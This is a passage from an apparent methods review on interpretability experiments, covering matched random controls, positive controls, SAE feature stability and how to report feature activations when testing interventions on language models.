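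### Controls for damage and for failed interventions

The four runs can show what a feature depends on, but only if the interventions work as intended. The most direct control uses the same layers but blocks edges that should not matter. In Khan and colleagues' fine-tuned model, blocking the markers' edges to their names in layers 14 to 17 lowered the rate of name-following mistakes by about 51 points. Blocking the markers' edges to the text, the question or the other options, or the edges between names and descriptions, changed the rate by at most 5.9 points in any four-layer window.

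The experiment did not match the number of edges blocked in the control and the main intervention. However, the text blocked in the control made up 38.5% of all tokens, compared with 2.5% for an option's own name and description together, and it received more of the markers' attention in the middle layers than the names did. The control therefore removed more than the main intervention but had far less effect, so general damage is unlikely to explain the main intervention's effect.

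Matching is essential when the control is smaller than the main intervention. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested a route of four attention edges whose removal eliminated about two thirds of an effect. It compared this route with 1,000 random sets of four edges from the same group of 32, then restricted the comparison to sets with the same edge types and destination. Half of these matched sets removed less than 10% of the effect, and the chosen route was at the 99th percentile. Some random sets in the wider comparison removed more than the chosen route, so the paper claims only that the route is unusually strong.

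The number of random sets matters because their effects can differ greatly. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared selected sets of 100 heads with random sets from the same layers, and with random sets that also had similar attention to the image. One selected set had a larger effect than all 20 attention-matched sets, but at least one of the 20 layer-matched sets had an effect at least as large. With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 5%. For two comparisons, the paper used 250 sets, which lowers this limit to 0.4%. Many experiments include only one random set, which provides almost no information about how much the effects vary.

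An intervention can have a much larger effect than random controls and still be unspecific. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), removing heads selected for a copying task had an average effect of 0.412 nats (a unit based on the logarithm of a probability), compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for heads from the same layers. But removing the selected heads also affected an arithmetic task. The difference between the effects on the two tasks was 0.139 nats, within the range of −0.130 to 0.163 that covers 90% of random choices. The selected heads were clearly important, but the results do not rule out that part of the effect came from general disruption.

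For features, the equivalent control is to measure other features at the same positions. Suppose masking the context turns off a feature at "gas". If the mask also turns off most features unrelated to gases or negation, the result is weak evidence about this one. The control features should be active about as often as the feature of interest and about as far above their thresholds, because a small disturbance can turn off any feature that is barely active. It also helps to include features whose behaviour is already known. For example, the mask should turn off a feature that predicts "board" from an earlier "chalkboard" but leave on a feature that responds to the word "told".

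Choosing features by how much their removal worsens the model's predictions can favor features peculiar to one SAE. Delisle and Tan ranked SAE features this way. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second SAE trained from a different starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Many of the top features jointly reconstruct massive activations, and removing one did damage mainly because the others no longer cancelled out correctly. A verdict about such a feature may reflect the particular SAE more than the language model. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing features that recur in separately trained SAEs.

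When a feature survives, the researcher also has to show that the intervention could have had an effect. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues, a linear classifier used a direction in the markers' states to detect the correct name. When the researchers removed that direction, the model's mistakes stayed the same. But the edit changed the difference between the options' scores by only 0.11 on average, compared with 0.20 for removing a random direction. It was too weak to test whether the model uses the direction, so the researchers draw no conclusion from it.

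Zhang found a similar null result and added a positive control. Removing or amplifying the part of the state from which a classifier could predict the right answer changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Zhang then added a direction that favours a different answer, at the same layer and position. On the task with shapes, this changed 2.8% to 3.8% of answers, compared with at most 0.4% for random directions. Interventions at that layer could therefore affect the answer, if only slightly, which makes the null result more meaningful. For a context knockout, a suitable positive control is a feature at the same layer and position that is known to depend on context.

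Isolated-token runs need a control for input length. Huynh and colleagues replaced the five irrelevant images with black ones of the same size. Averaged over three models, accuracy fell by 3.2 points with black images and by 13.3 points with real ones, so about a quarter of the loss came from the additional tokens rather than their content. A researcher can similarly compare "gas" alone with "gas" after forty neutral filler tokens. If the feature is active in both runs, the added length did not turn it on or off. If it is active in only one, the filler may not be neutral, or the feature may be sensitive to position.

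The way researchers report the result can also create a false difference between features. A feature close to its threshold can turn off even though the state has hardly changed, as in the earlier example. Another feature that falls from 10 to 2 still counts as active despite losing 80% of its activation. Counting only which features remain active would label the first as dependent on context and the second as lexical. Both cases become visible if researchers report the pre-activation, the activation kept and the share of positions where the feature still fires. Readers can also use these values to apply a different cutoff without repeating the experiment.
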